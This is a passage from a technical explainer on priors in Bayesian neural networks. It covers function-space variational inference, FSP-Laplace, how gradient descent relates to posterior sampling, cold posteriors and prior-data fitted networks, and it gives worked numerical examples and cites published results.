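Independent contributions add up, so 100 inputs give 32 nats and 10,000 give about 3,200. The least upper bound is infinite, even though the two distributions differ only moderately at any one input.

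The divergence between a finite network and a Gaussian process can be infinite even when it is measured at only a few inputs. Suppose the model draws random straight lines, f(x) = ax + b. Then f(0) − 2f(1) + f(2) is always 0. Under a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel, this combination has a Gaussian distribution with positive variance, so it equals exactly 0 with probability 0. The divergence is therefore infinite at these three inputs, because an event with probability 1 under the model has probability 0 under the target.

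*Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* (Burt, Ober and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version. With p weights, a network's values at more than p inputs lie on a surface of at most p dimensions. A non-degenerate Gaussian process, which can vary in infinitely many independent directions, gives such a surface zero probability. The divergence is therefore infinite in both directions for nearly all common networks. It is infinite even between two one-hidden-layer ReLU networks of different widths whose weights have ordinary densities.

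The objective used by Sun and colleagues can still be finite on small measurement sets, so their method can run. But adding inputs does not bring it closer to a usable exact objective, because the exact objective is minus infinity for every setting of the network. Burt and colleagues stress that networks can still approximate Gaussian processes well; the problem is using KL divergence to measure the approximation.

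Burt and colleagues also tested the finite-set estimate on linear regression, where the exact posterior and the exact divergence are both known. One variant kept its measurement set fixed, another redrew the set at every step, and a third also used the sample-based slope estimator. All three overfitted to some extent. Redrawing the set came closest to the true posterior, and the slope estimator generally made the match worse. They left out the heavier weight on the divergence, so their test doesn't show how much that would have helped.

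### Keeping the divergence finite

One remedy is to restrict the target to priors that some weight distribution on the network can induce. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) derives both the prior and the approximate posterior from weight distributions on the same network. The divergence between the two distributions over functions then can't exceed the divergence between the two weight distributions, which is finite. However, the designer again has to find a weight distribution that induces a suitable prior.

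The same method avoids the slope estimator by linearising the network. It replaces the network with its first-order expansion around the mean weights m:

f_L(x; w) = f(x; m) + J(x)(w − m)

where J(x) holds the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. If the weights are Gaussian with covariance S, the function values are Gaussian too, with mean f(x; m) and covariance J(x) S J(x′)ᵀ between inputs x and x′. The divergence at a measurement set then has an exact formula. But the expansion is accurate only for small changes in the weights, and a linearised network still varies in at most p directions, so its divergence from a Gaussian process stays infinite.

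Cinquin and Bamler (2024), in *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence*, combine the linearised network with a modified divergence. At M measurement inputs they compute

KL( N(m₁, Σ₁ + γM·I) ‖ N(m₂, Σ₂ + γM·I) )

where m₁ and Σ₁ are the network's mean and covariance, m₂ and Σ₂ are the target's, and γ is a small positive number. The added variance gives the network some probability in every direction. Consider a direction in which the target has variance 1 and the network has none. Adding 0.01 to both variances turns an infinite divergence into 1.8 nats, while adding 10^(−10) turns it into 11 nats.

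The total also stays finite as the number of inputs grows. If the network has no variance in a direction where the target has variance λ, measured per input, that direction contributes at most λ/(2γ). The values of λ add up to the target's average variance, which is finite.

This adds a setting, γ, that does not come from the designer's beliefs. A larger γ weakens the influence of the prior, and Cinquin and Bamler recommend making it just large enough to avoid numerical errors, usually 10^(−10). They cite a guarantee that the estimate's error shrinks as 1/√M, where M is the number of inputs. But for a kernel of amplitude 1 and this γ, the bound contains a factor of about 5 × 10²⁹, so it is far too loose to be useful at the 500 inputs they typically use. In their experiments, the estimate still converged quickly, except for very rough priors with very small γ.

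*Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (Wild, Hu and Sejdinovic, 2022) replaces the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance. In the direction where the target has variance 1 and the network has none, the squared 2-Wasserstein distance is 1, which is finite, so no γ is needed. The method uses a network only for the posterior mean and takes the uncertainty from an approximate Gaussian process. These two parts can disagree. Under a periodic prior, Cinquin and Bamler found that the covariance was periodic but the mean was not.

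Both objectives still trade fit against distance from the target, but neither is guaranteed to be a lower bound on the evidence. The optimum of either one need not be the exact posterior, even with unlimited measurement inputs and a flexible family for q. The usual family, with independent Gaussian weights, is very restrictive. *Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes* (2026) treats the expressiveness of the approximate posterior as a central design choice.

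### Function-space priors for the Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation trains a network to a single good solution and then fits a Gaussian around it, using the curvature of the training objective to set the spread. Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues (2024), in *FSP-Laplace*, give this method a Gaussian process prior without computing any divergence between distributions. They train the network to minimise

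−log p(D | w) + ½ ‖f_w − μ‖²

where μ is the prior mean and the norm measures how strongly the kernel disfavours a function. They estimate the norm at a set C of measurement inputs, which they call context points:

‖f_w − μ‖² ≈ (f_w(C) − μ(C))ᵀ K(C, C)⁻¹ (f_w(C) − μ(C))

Up to a constant, half of this quantity is the negative log density that the Gaussian process gives to the network's values at C.

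With the earlier RBF kernel exp(−(x − x′)²), which has amplitude and lengthscale 1, a mean of 0, and context points at 0 and 0.5, the kernel value between the two points is 0.78. A function with value 1 at both points has a penalty of 1/(1 + 0.78) = 0.56. A function that drops from 1 to −1 has a penalty of 1/(1 − 0.78) = 4.5, because the kernel makes such a sudden change improbable. With only the point at 0, both penalties would be 0.5. The estimate never exceeds the true penalty, because it equals the smallest penalty of any function with the same values at the context points. Cinquin and colleagues draw new context points at every step, so a small set is enough during training.

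After training, they linearise the network around the solution w\* and compute the curvature. The prior contributes

J(C)ᵀ K(C, C)⁻¹ J(C)

and the data contribute a similar term. This calculation happens only once, so it can use many more context points, and a low-rank approximation avoids storing a matrix with both a row and a column for every weight. Rounding errors can make some variances explode. Cinquin and colleagues therefore discard directions until the posterior variance at each context point is no larger than the prior variance, as it must be in a linear model with Gaussian noise.

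The method approximates the posterior with one Gaussian around one solution, so it misses other solutions that fit equally well. The linearised prior is also an approximation. It projects the Gaussian process onto the functions that small weight changes around w\* can produce and gives all other functions zero probability. This projected prior depends on the data because w\* does. Cinquin and colleagues prove that their objective finds a most probable function when the solution may lie slightly outside the set of functions the network can represent, but they only conjecture this when the solution must lie within that set.

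A similar penalty can be added to an ordinary weight prior. *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) subtracts λR(w) from a standard variational objective, where R(w) penalises functions that are unlikely under the kernel. This is equivalent to replacing the weight prior p(w) with one proportional to p(w)e^(−λR(w)), which avoids an infinite divergence. The resulting prior over functions depends on the network architecture and p(w) as well as the kernel, so it differs from the Gaussian process prior.

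Another option is to drop the weight prior and train a group of networks together. *Functional-prior-based approaches to Bayesian PDE-constrained inversion using physics-informed neural networks* (2026) calculates how each network's outputs should change at chosen inputs, then converts those changes into weight updates. The networks are then treated as samples from the posterior, so the number of networks limits how well they can represent it. Other work uses sampling methods, including *Functional Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024).

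### Comparing the methods

Cinquin and Bamler compared six ways of training Bayesian networks on 11 regression datasets, using the same architecture and five-fold cross-validation. They ranked the methods by test log-likelihood and gave the same rank to methods whose error bars overlapped the best score. Their regularised method had the best average rank, 1.5. Sun and colleagues' method averaged 2.0, the linearised method with a weight prior 2.7, and standard variational inference over weights 3.5. Cinquin and Bamler fitted the kernels' parameters to the training data, so the comparison doesn't show the value of a prior chosen in advance.

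A network can predict well without behaving as if it had the target prior, so Cinquin and Bamler measured the 2-Wasserstein distance from each method's posterior to the exact Gaussian process posterior on five small datasets. On wine quality, the distance was 0.057 for their method and 0.122 for that of Sun and colleagues. On concrete strength, it was 0.050 and 0.065. A sparse Gaussian process, which summarises the data with a small set of points, was closer still, at 0.017 and 0.013, so someone who wants the Gaussian process posterior itself may not need a network.

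The network's own inductive bias can reduce prediction error. For monthly carbon dioxide levels in Hawaii, FSP-Laplace had a mean squared error of 8.9, compared with 28.3 for the standard Laplace approximation and 35.7 for the exact Gaussian process with the same prior. All the networks received periodic input features. A network that reproduced the Gaussian process exactly would have had the same error, so FSP-Laplace improved on it by departing from it. The Gaussian process still had a much better log-likelihood, because the networks underestimated the noise.

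The other task was to predict currents in the Gulf of Mexico from a few drifting buoys, with a kernel that encoded physical properties of fluid flow. The exact Gaussian process had the lowest error, 0.013, followed by FSP-Laplace at 0.017 and the standard Laplace approximation at 0.032. In Cinquin and Bamler's version of the test, the regularised method had an error of 0.021 and the linearised method with a weight prior had an error of 0.034. They suggest that the kernel already described the flow so well that the network's additional bias made the predictions worse.

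A prior over functions can also make performance depend less on network size. Sun and colleagues tested this on tasks where a system repeatedly chooses actions and learns from the rewards. They scored each method by how much reward it lost to wrong choices, on a scale where random choice scores 100. Widening a single hidden layer from 50 to 500 units worsened the average score of standard variational inference from 53 to 66, while their method stayed near 42. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* cites two studies in which Gaussian process priors made networks more robust when choosing which experiment to run next.

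### Where the measurement inputs decide the result

The choice of measurement inputs mattered most in tests of whether a network recognises that an image is unfamiliar. Cinquin and Bamler trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, then tested how well a single threshold on the network's uncertainty separated handwritten digits from clothing. The measurement inputs were either largely random pixels or images from KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. Cinquin and colleagues ran the same test with FSP-Laplace.

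| Method | Digits and clothing separated, random inputs | Digits and clothing separated, KMNIST inputs | Clothing classified correctly, random / KMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSP-Laplace | 79.7% | 99.4% | 90.9% / 90.9% |
| Regularised KL divergence | 85.3% | 99.7% | 91.0% / 90.9% |
| Sun and colleagues | 92.5% | 97.5% | 91.0% / 90.6% |
| Linearised network with a weight prior | 80.2% | 77.9% | 90.9% / 90.7% |

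Changing the measurement inputs from random pixels to handwritten characters raised the separation score of FSP-Laplace by almost 20 percentage points. Its accuracy on clothing stayed the same, so an ordinary test set would not have shown the difference. Because the characters look far more like digits than random pixels do, the designer had in effect supplied a hint about the test. But the hint doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the characters also helped in the reverse test, where networks trained on digits had to recognise clothing as unfamiliar. There, FSP-Laplace improved from 89.5% to 97.7%, and the regularised method from 92.1% to 98.0%.

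Using the characters as measurement inputs did not improve the weight-prior method in the clothing test. Measurement inputs can only enforce what the prior implies at those inputs, and this method's induced prior probably implied too little uncertainty at the characters. The regularised method did improve, but its calibration error on clothing doubled from 0.02 to 0.04.

The number of measurement inputs needed depends on the target prior. In one dimension, the regularised method reproduced a smooth RBF prior with ten inputs, but a rough Matérn prior needed about a hundred. Computation grows with the cube of the number of inputs. For images, Cinquin and Bamler used only 20 to 25 per step, in 784 dimensions. The activation function also mattered. Small ReLU networks tended to underfit under smooth priors and to lose their uncertainty under rough ones, while small tanh networks worked with most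 standard kernels.

A well-chosen measurement set can't compensate for a poor target prior. Cinquin and colleagues acknowledge that prior knowledge is hard to state explicitly for high-dimensional inputs such as images, and that it is still unclear how to find good function-space priors for them.

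## Whether gradient descent gives the answer that the prior implies

A carefully chosen weight prior helps only if trained networks resemble draws from its posterior. Ordinary gradient descent does not compute that posterior. It uses the prior only to draw the initial weights, or as a penalty on the weights if the designer adds one.

Guess-and-check repeatedly draws weights from the prior until a network fits every training example. If the data are free of noise, that network is a random draw from the exact posterior. With the gate-counting prior of the OR and XOR example, guess-and-check would return OR in 8/9 of runs.

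Gradient descent can return functions with different frequencies than guess-and-check does, even in a network with a single weight. Suppose the prior on that weight is uniform between 0 and 10. The only weights that fit the data are those from 2 to 3, which compute function A, and those from 7 to 9, which compute function B. The loss slopes down towards A's interval from everywhere below 6, and towards B's from everywhere above 6. Guess-and-check returns A with probability 1/3, because A has a third of the fitting weights. Gradient descent starting from a weight drawn from the prior returns A with probability 0.6, because 60% of the prior is below 6.

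### Experiments in which the two agree

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) estimated both probabilities for a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units. They trained it on 10,000 images of handwritten digits to tell even digits from odd ones. They identified each function by the labels it gave to 100 test images, so about 10³⁰ different functions could fit the training set.

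For gradient descent, they trained a million networks from fresh random starts, stopped each one when it first made no training errors, and counted how often each labelling appeared. Guess-and-check would never finish on 10,000 images, so they approximated the posterior with that of the Gaussian process that the network approaches at infinite width, drew a million functions from it, and converted the outputs into labels.

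The average test error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The two samples shared 913 labellings, which accounted for 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the posterior draws. A few tens of labellings made up 90% of the probability in both cases, and each one's probability under training was usually within a factor of ten of its probability under the posterior. The two probabilities were also correlated for convolutional networks on clothing images, a recurrent network on film reviews, and several variants of gradient descent.

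A factor of ten is small on a scale of 10³⁰, but it can matter to a designer. If the odds of OR against XOR should be 8 to 1, an error that large could change the probability of OR from 89% to 44% or 99%. The comparison also uses the posterior of an infinitely wide network. Sampling with the tangent kernel, which in theory governs gradient descent in such a network, found the labellings of only 65.8% of the trained networks, a worse match than the Gaussian process gave. Mingard and colleagues suspect this is because the theory assumes tiny steps.

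Mingard's (2025) Oxford thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, includes a similar comparison for the seven-bit Boolean networks described earlier. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. If ε is 10%, it fits 64 examples about 0.1% of the time. Mingard averages this probability over the five most accurate functions at each level of complexity, then multiplies by the prior probability of that level to get an approximate posterior over complexity. This posterior captured the main trends in the trained networks for three target functions and training sets of 32, 64 and 100 inputs, whether the networks had a strong or a weaker bias towards simplicity. Because the test groups functions by complexity, it doesn't show whether gradient descent finds each function with the right frequency.

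The agreement weakened on harder images. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the overall scores of the trained convolutional networks and the Gaussian process differed by at most 1.4 percentage points. But the Gaussian process misclassified two of the test images about 75% of the time, while the trained networks misclassified them about 5% of the time. Mingard concludes that the trained networks had learned features that the Gaussian process could not capture.

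Five-layer tanh networks with very large starting weights showed a different mismatch. A single draw from the Gaussian process posterior had an average error of 41.0% on handwritten digits, compared with 9.8% for a trained network. But majority votes over many draws and over many trained networks gave almost the same labels. Gradient descent apparently found the centre of the posterior instead of a random point in it. This improves accuracy but hides uncertainty, even in an average of several trained networks.

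### Random networks that fit the data

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, explain how guess-and-check can generalise even when a network has far more weights than training examples. They assume that a narrow "teacher" network could have produced the labels. Let p be the probability that a random draw from the prior computes the same function as the teacher. Guess-and-check needs at most about 1/p draws on average, so it in effect chooses from a list of 1/p functions that was fixed before the data arrived. A function with error ε or more fits N examples with probability at most e^(−εN). If

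N > [log(1/p) + 3 log(2/δ)] / ε

the chosen function has error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

The probability p can be much larger than you would expect from the number of weights. Suppose each weight takes one of 16 values, including 0, and the network has 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and no biases. The network copies a teacher with five hidden units if five of its own units have the teacher's weights and the other 995 have an outgoing weight of 0, whatever their incoming weights are. This fixes 1,500 of the 101,000 weights, so p is at least 16^(−1500). For an error below 10% with 95% confidence, the bound requires about 42,000 examples, whereas a bound that counted every weight would require 2.8 million.

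The same calculation allows for about 10^1806 draws, so guess-and-check is not a practical training method. The theorem also applies only to random draws. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) uses guess-and-check in its experiments because gradient descent might favour particular regions of the weights that fit.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, compared gradient descent with guess-and-check. The task, telling the digits 0 and 7 apart after training on 16 images, was small enough for guess-and-check to work. When the starting weights were uniform between −1 and 1, both methods averaged about 83% test accuracy. With a standard, smaller scale for the starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guess-and-check hardly changed.

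Rescaling the weights of their ReLU networks never changes the predicted class, so the two uniform weight priors induce the same prior over classifiers and the same posterior. Yet gradient descent gave very different results for the two. With large starting weights, the loss almost vanishes as soon as the network fits the training examples, so training nearly stops while the boundary between the classes is still close to them. Making the networks wider also helped gradient descent but not guess-and-check.

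Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, extended the comparison to 600 training images and ten classes, using networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. They estimated how many fitting weight settings give each test accuracy. Their algorithm flips a few weights at a time and favours accuracies it has visited less often. The correction needed to even out the visits shows how common each accuracy is. The longest run took 645 hours. For their basic network on handwritten digits, the results were:

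| Training images | Typical random network that fits | Gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap also shrank in most of their other tests. Pakman and colleagues suggest that this reconciles Peleg and Hein's result with simulations on larger datasets, in which typical networks that fit the training data often generalised as well as trained ones. But a gap of 13.5 points is still large, and their data do not show whether it would disappear with more images.

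Gradient descent can also do better than the exact posterior when the prior is poor. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that reconstruct a matrix with a simple structure from a few measurements. It compares gradient descent with guess-and-check, which draws random weights from the prior until they fit the measurements. Alexander and colleagues prove that, for certain activation functions, widening the network eventually makes guess-and-check no better than ignoring the data. With two linear layers, each entry of the learned matrix is a sum of many small random terms. As the width grows, the entries become independent Gaussians, so the measurements give no information about the unmeasured directions. Earlier proofs show that gradient descent generalises well on this problem. Alexander and colleagues also prove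 that in linear networks with normalised weights, guess-and-check approaches perfect generalisation as depth increases.

### Parity functions

The sharpest disagreement concerns parity, which exact Bayesian learning with mean-field networks can acquire from polynomially many examples, by Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem.

Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, prove that gradient descent fails to learn a fixed parity under common conditions. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained from Gaussian starting weights with a little Gaussian noise added at each step. Such a network can compute the parity of k bits, but after training, its correlation with the parity is almost certainly below e^(−k/18) unless the width, the number of steps or another setting is exponentially large in k.

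The gradient for a hidden unit depends on how strongly the parity correlates with whether the unit is switched on. For random Gaussian weights and no bias, the average square of this correlation is below 6e^(−k/4). When k is 200, a typical correlation is therefore less than 4 × 10^(−11), and the steps are almost a random walk. More data would not help, because the proof uses the exact average gradient over all possible inputs. The proof relies on a simplified loss, and with ordinary settings its constants require parities of several hundred bits. In experiments, gradient descent fails at much smaller sizes.

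What gradient descent can learn depends on the starting weights. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, show that it can efficiently learn the parity of all the input bits when each starting weight is randomly +1 or −1, but that adding enough Gaussian noise to these weights prevents it from learning. The correlation bound helps explain the difference. When a unit's incoming weights all have the same size, its correlation with the parity can shrink as slowly as 1/√k, which leaves a usable gradient.

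Bayesian methods can also fail on parity if the prior gives it too little probability. Mingard's thesis describes a network trained by sampling from its posterior, with each weight restricted to a few values. With seven input bits, the sampler eventually learned parities of up to four bits, but never did better than chance on parities of six or seven. Mingard attributes this failure to the tiny prior probability of those functions. Learning parity therefore requires both a prior that makes it plausible and a procedure that can find it.

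### Local search and intermediate answers

Kaarel Hänni argues in *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes with sth like solomonoff* that conditioning a prior on data and training by gradient descent are usually completely different learning algorithms. Gradient descent can make only small changes that each reduce the error. A simple function may have a large posterior probability but be unreachable by such changes. Hänni therefore regards the success of trained networks as weak evidence that Bayesian neural networks would generalise well, and says he does not know whether they would.

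In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a discussion with Hänni and Lucius Bushnaq, Dmitry Vaintrob similarly argues that training favors efficient solutions only among those close to what the network has already learned, so every solution needs a plausible learning history. Bushnaq had presented deep learning as a rough approximation to Solomonoff induction. He agreed that it matters greatly whether training can find a solution, and called his own account simplified.

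A designer can supply part of the learning history as extra training targets. For example, a network learning the parity of four bits could also be trained to output the XOR of the first two bits and the XOR of the last two. Each step then combines only two values, so the network does not have to discover the whole parity at once. A comment under *A circuit prior in NN-bayes* reports that ordinary training works in practice with these intermediate targets, while fixed-kernel methods still need exponential time or data. The experiments it describes, on parities of up to 16 bits, are informal and still in progress.

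The extra answers also give a Bayesian more data, but a Bayesian with a suitable prior could have learned the parity without them. The extra answers change which functions gradient descent can reach. A designer who wants a network to learn a function made of many steps may therefore need to change the training task as well as the prior.

This also limits what we can conclude from the experiments by Mingard and colleagues, which found close agreement in wide networks on fairly easy tasks, where hidden units can stay near their starting values. Agreement is much less certain when the hidden units have to learn intermediate values, as they would under a circuit prior.

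### Sampling from the posterior

The sampler that Tran and colleagues used belongs to a family of random walks through weight space called Markov chain Monte Carlo. *BayesDLL* (2023), a description of a software library, gives the update for one of the simplest members, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics:

w ← w + (η/2) ∇[log p(w) + (|D|/|B|) log p(B | w)] + √η ε

Here B is a random batch of the data, |D|/|B| scales its likelihood up to the full dataset, and ε is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1 for each weight. After an initial period, the visited weight settings serve as samples from the posterior.

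In the earlier example of an unknown constant, the exact posterior had mean 1 and variance 0.5. With η = 0.1, each update moves w a tenth of the way towards 1 and adds noise with variance 0.1. The visited values settle into a distribution with mean 1 and variance 0.526. A smaller η brings the variance closer to 0.5 but slows exploration. Without the noise, the method is ordinary gradient descent and converges to 1.

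Stochastic gradient descent already has noise because each batch is different. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) notes that it would act as a Langevin sampler if this noise were constant and equally strong in every direction. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that with a constant step size, the weights keep moving around an optimum, and with suitable settings their distribution approximates the posterior. Both ideas are most useful near a single solution, and they do not ensure that training visits separate solutions in the right proportions.

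Hänni doubts that a practical sampler would do so either. He expects it to move from its starting point to a nearby solution and stay there for any realistic amount of computing time, which would make it more like gradient descent than exact Bayesian learning.

Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, give reasons to be more optimistic about large networks. Their simplest example is a linear network with M hidden units,

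f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_M b_M) x

Suppose the data require the sum in brackets to equal 1. With one unit, a₁ and b₁ must have the same sign, so the solutions form two separate curves, and a sampler must cross a region of poor fit to move between them. With two or more units, the solutions form one connected set. With M units, the covariance between a unit's two weights is 1/M. At 100 units this is 0.01, and each weight's variance is almost the same as under the prior.

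Kobialka and colleagues found similar behaviour in ReLU networks, using up to ten million posterior samples. A network with extra units can divide the same function among them in many ways, which connects regions of the posterior that would be separate in a smaller network. They argue that this helps explain why samplers that start from trained networks have recently succeeded. Their theory describes the posterior close to solutions that fit well with small weights, and it does not guarantee that a sampler can find a hard function such as parity.

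### Ensembles and variational methods

An ensemble trains several networks from different random starts and averages their predictions. The members are draws from the distribution that gradient descent produces, so adding members does not correct a mismatch between that distribution and the posterior. In the one-weight example, about 60% of the members would compute A however large the ensemble was.

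Some methods also push the members apart. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe Stein variational gradient descent, which moves member i in the direction

(1/M) Σⱼ [k(wⱼ, wᵢ) ∇ log p(wⱼ | D) + ∇k(wⱼ, wᵢ)]

where M is the number of members, k measures how close two weight settings are, and the gradients are with respect to wⱼ. The first term pulls the members towards probable weights, and the second keeps them from collapsing onto the same solution. Very different weights can still compute the same function, so other versions push apart the members' predictions instead.

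Most variational methods approximate the posterior with independent Gaussians, which ignore correlations between weights. Suppose two weights each have posterior variance 1 and their correlation is −0.9, and the network uses only their sum. The exact variance of the sum is 0.2. The independent Gaussians that minimize the usual KL divergence each have a variance of 0.19, so the sum has a variance of 0.38. The approximation therefore overstates the uncertainty in the prediction, even though it understates the uncertainty in each weight.

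### Sharpened posteriors

Sharpening, which often improves a Bayesian network's predictions, replaces the posterior with a "cold" posterior:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

with a temperature T below 1. The ordinary posterior has T = 1. For a Gaussian posterior, lowering T to 0.1 keeps the mean and divides the variance by ten. As T approaches 0, all the probability concentrates on the weights with the highest posterior density.

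If the prior and likelihood were right and the inference exact, sharpening should give no systematic benefit. Wenzel and colleagues drew wide attention to the effect in 2020, and researchers still disagree about its cause. One explanation is a bad prior over the weights. Cheng and colleagues recount that an earlier study led by Fortuin found that priors better matched to the architecture could improve predictions and change the strength of the effect.

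Another explanation is that the likelihood is wrong. People who build image datasets often remove ambiguous pictures, so the labels are more reliable than a standard likelihood assumes. Training also often uses altered copies of the same image, which are not independent examples. Izmailov and colleagues found in 2021 that these copies accounted for most of the effect in their experiments, which used unusually accurate sampling. But Nabarro and colleagues found in 2022 that the effect could persist even when the Bayesian model treated the copies properly.

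Inaccurate inference could also be responsible. In the example with two correlated weights, the variational method gave the sum a variance of 0.38 instead of 0.2. A temperature of about 0.53 would correct the variance, even though the prior and likelihood were right. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found the same kind of compensation in variational methods for neural networks.

Cheng and colleagues tested how much the prior and the inference method each matter. They used three image datasets without altered copies of the images, temperatures from 1 down to 10^(−7), and four kinds of weight prior that differ mainly in how often they produce extreme values. Accuracy and the effect of temperature depended little on the kind of prior and much more on the inference method. Variational methods with independent Gaussians benefited strongly from lower temperatures, while results for the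 Laplace approximation varied. Ensembles that pushed their members' predictions apart were more sensitive to temperature than those that pushed their members' weights apart.

They recommend choosing the inference method and tuning the temperature before spending much effort on simple weight priors. All four of their priors were simple distributions over weights with fixed settings, so the experiment does not show that a prior matched to a target distribution over functions would have equally little effect. Tran and colleagues found gains from matching priors this way, using a sampling method.

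Sharpening also helps outside image classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) tested five temperatures in Bayesian Q-learning, where a system learns the value of its actions by trial and error, and found that lower temperatures went with better performance on a set of simple video games. But this improvement is ambiguous for someone who wants a particular prior, because the low temperature may correct an error in the inference or compensate for a prior or likelihood that does not suit the task. In the second case, the network predicts better because it no longer follows the designer's stated beliefs.

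## Training a network on data sampled from the prior

A designer who can simulate a prior can avoid distributions over weights. The designer writes a program that draws random datasets from the prior, then trains one network to fill in missing labels in them. This network, called a prior-data fitted network, takes a whole dataset as input and learns to make the predictions that a Bayesian with that prior would make.

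Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced the method. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a function from the prior.
2. Draw some inputs and compute the function's labels for them, adding noise if the prior includes noise.
3. Hide some of the labels. Give the network the complete examples, together with the inputs that have lost their labels.
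4. Change the network's weights by one gradient step to lower −log q(y | x, D). Here D is the set of complete examples, x is an input with hidden label y, and q is the probability that the network gives to that label.

The network is usually a transformer. In each layer, a step called attention gives every example a weighted average of information from other examples. The network computes the weights from the examples themselves. Müller and colleagues leave out the usual position markers, so the order of the examples makes no difference. They also vary the number of complete examples so one network can handle datasets of different sizes. For numerical labels, the network divides the range of values into bins and gives each bin a probability.

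After training, the weights stay fixed. The user gives the network a real dataset and a new input, and the network returns a prediction in a single pass. Some other forms of meta-learning instead finish with ordinary training on the real dataset.

### Why the best network is the Bayesian one

The sampler defines a joint probability p(D, x, y), which factors into p(D, x) · p(y | x, D). The second factor is the posterior predictive distribution under the sampler's prior. The average training loss is therefore

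E[−log q(y | x, D)]

= E over D and x of [ −Σ p(y | x, D) log q(y | x, D) ]

= E over D and x of [ H(p) + KL(p ‖ q) ]

where the sum runs over the possible labels y, and H(p) is the entropy of the posterior predictive distribution. The entropy doesn't depend on the network. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. The loss is therefore lowest when the network outputs the exact posterior predictive distribution for every dataset and input that the sampler can produce.

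The proof uses no formula for the prior or the posterior, so the method needs only samples from the prior. Markov chain methods need the posterior density up to a constant, and variational methods usually need the prior density. The method therefore suits beliefs about discrete rules. Suppose the sampler draws Boolean functions from the gate-counting prior and shows the network the first three outputs. In 98,000 draws, OR appears about 8,000 times and XOR about 1,000 times. Their first three outputs are the same, so the network cannot distinguish these 9,000 cases. The hidden output is 1 in 8/9 of them, so the best prediction for the probability of a 1 is 8/9.

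This training is also easier for gradient descent than ordinary training. Every run has the same optimum, a network that outputs the probability itself, so gradient descent no longer has to find OR in 8/9 of runs and XOR in the rest.

A trained network can still miss this optimum, and the gap between its predictions and the exact ones is called the amortisation error. For some priors this error must be large, because sampling can be much easier than inference. For example, a sampler can pick a secret 128-bit key and encrypt a few messages with it almost instantly, but the network would have to break the cipher to predict the encryption of another message exactly.

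As with measurement inputs, the designer's choice of inputs matters, because the loss says nothing about datasets that the sampler never produces.

### The coin example

Suppose a network has to predict the next toss of a coin with an unknown probability of heads. A sampler draws this probability uniformly between 0 and 1, tosses the coin eleven times, and hides the last toss. Every number of heads in the first ten tosses is equally likely, so about 100,000 of 1.1 million simulated datasets have seven heads. The hidden toss is heads in about 66,700 of those, so the network's best prediction after seven heads in ten tosses is a 0.667 probability of heads.

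This agrees with the exact formula. If the probability of heads has a Beta(a, b) distribution, the prediction after h heads in n tosses is

(a + h) / (a + b + n)

as if the learner had already seen a heads and b tails. The uniform distribution is Beta(1, 1), which gives 8/12. A second sampler might draw coins from Beta(10, 10), which has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.11. A network trained on its coins should answer 17/30, or 0.567. The architecture, the loss and the ten observed tosses are all the same as before, so the difference comes entirely from the sampler.

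To combine the two beliefs, the designer flips a fair coin for each dataset to decide which sampler to use. Seven heads in ten has probability 0.091 under the uniform sampler and 0.126 under the other, so their posterior weights are 0.42 and 0.58. The best answer becomes 0.609, and the network learns to give it without anyone calculating those weights.

The sampler also determines how often each kind of dataset appears in training. Datasets of ten heads make up 9% of those from the uniform sampler but only 0.5% of those from Beta(10, 10). A network trained on the Beta(10, 10) sampler could be inaccurate after ten heads without adding much to its average loss.

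### Tests on known priors

Müller and colleagues first tested the method on Gaussian processes with a fixed kernel, for which the exact answer is known. In their plots, the network's means and confidence intervals were almost identical to the exact ones. The match held for datasets of up to 2,000 examples and improved as the network trained on more simulated datasets.

If the kernel's amplitude and lengthscale are random, the exact formula no longer applies. The designer only has to add a line to the sampler, while other methods must either choose one good kernel or run a Markov chain over many. The network's predictions had a lower loss than those of both alternatives. The network was also more than 200 times faster than choosing a kernel and at least 1,000 times faster than running the Markov chain.

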